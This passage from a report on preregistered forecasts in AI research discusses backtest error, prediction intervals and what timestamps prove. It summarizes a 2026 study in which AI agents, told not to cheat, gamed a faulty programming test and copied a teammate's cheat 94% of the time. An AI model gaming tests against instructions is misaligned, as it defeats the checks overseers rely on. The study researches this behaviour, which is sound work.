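Subtracting a method's backtest error from its error on a new forecast is useful for cost forecasts. If a method has an average absolute log error of 0.2 in backtests on held-out models and then misses a frontier model's cost by 0.5, the extra 0.3 suggests that the frontier model differs from the earlier ones in some way the method doesn't capture. A single miss could also be bad luck, so the comparison becomes informative only after several registered forecasts.

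### Registered studies in 2026

Some researchers now register numerical predictions along with the plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

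Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository with the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a prediction interval for each hypothesis. The intervals came from a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both chance variation in a count and uncertainty about the underlying rate. For example, if 12 of 60 agents cheated in an earlier experiment, the best guess for a new group of 84 is about 17. If the true rate were known to be 20%, an 80% interval would be roughly 12 to 21 agents. The beta-binomial interval is wider, about 10 to 25, because 60 agents give only a rough estimate of the rate.

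Even the wider interval assumes that the underlying rate stays the same in the new experiment. That is usually the most doubtful assumption in a forecast about a larger model.

Registering each experiment separately also let Vaid apply lessons from one experiment to the next. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were actual cheats. Vaid revised the detector, and over the next six experiments the figure was at least 99.4%. Vaid planned the pooled analysis only after all the experiments had finished, and labels the registered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory results.

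Every experiment had at least one interval, so Vaid could work out how often the outcomes fell inside. The main text reports odds ratios and p-values but not this frequency. Vaid plans to release the prediction files with the published article, so readers should be able to calculate it.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* registered a critical value of 0.435 ± 0.03, and its prediction failed clearly. Under the registered criterion, groups that started mostly wrong should have ended in a wrong consensus less than 20% of the time once the setting passed the critical value. The rate fell from 98% at the lowest setting tested to 75% at the highest, 1.00. The outcome is therefore censored. If a critical value exists, it is above 1.00, and the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 2.3. The ± 0.03 had no probability attached, so it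 can't receive an interval score.

Two days after registering that number, the researcher registered a table of predicted directions for a second experiment. The experiment tested three explanations for the groups' errors: the models favour whatever a claim asserts, they favour false content, or they favour what they already believe. The groups reached the correct answer both on true claims and on false claims that the researcher had reworded as denials, which made agreeing with the wording correct. Only the first explanation fits both results. Predicting directions was enough here because the rival explanations implied opposite outcomes. It would not be enough for fine-tuning cost, because nearly everyone would predict that a larger model needs fewer examples.

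In a later set of runs with another model, predictions of the groups' behaviour were right in 15 of 16 conditions. This result is a backtest, because the researcher had registered only the rule for choosing the claims and recomputed the predictions afterwards with the final method.

### What each time stamp proves

| Record | What it shows | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report, as at the NeurIPS workshops | Reviewers accepted the plan without seeing results | The authors had not already run the experiment |
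| Entry in a third-party registry | The text existed on that date | The authors had no results yet and made no rival entries |
| Commit in a project repository, as in Vaid's study | The text and its place in the project's history | The date, unless an outside host recorded the upload |
| Local file with a hash, as for 0.435 | The text matches the hash | The date, and that nobody replaced both the file and the hash |

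A time stamp can't prove that a study's result didn't exist when the study was registered. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could register a study after running it, or register several versions of it, and that at some point people have to trust each other. A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet avoids the time stamp problem, because the result can't exist yet either.

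A weak time stamp also matters less when a prediction fails, because people have little reason to backdate a forecast that turned out wrong. The local record of 0.435 is therefore easier to accept than it would be if the prediction had come true.

### Registered forecasts of fine-tuning cost

Neither Vaid nor the study of group consensus predicted a fine-tuning cost. The closest registered prediction is Lucca's, from Case 4. It amounts to a forecast of "not reached with 587", but it had no probability and was not about a larger model. Howe's registered and scored intervals, from Case 3, are for a delay within a training run that has already started.

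Other people may have registered forecasts of fine-tuning cost on forecasting platforms, in forum posts or in registries. Any forecasts in private registry entries would stay hidden until their authors released them.
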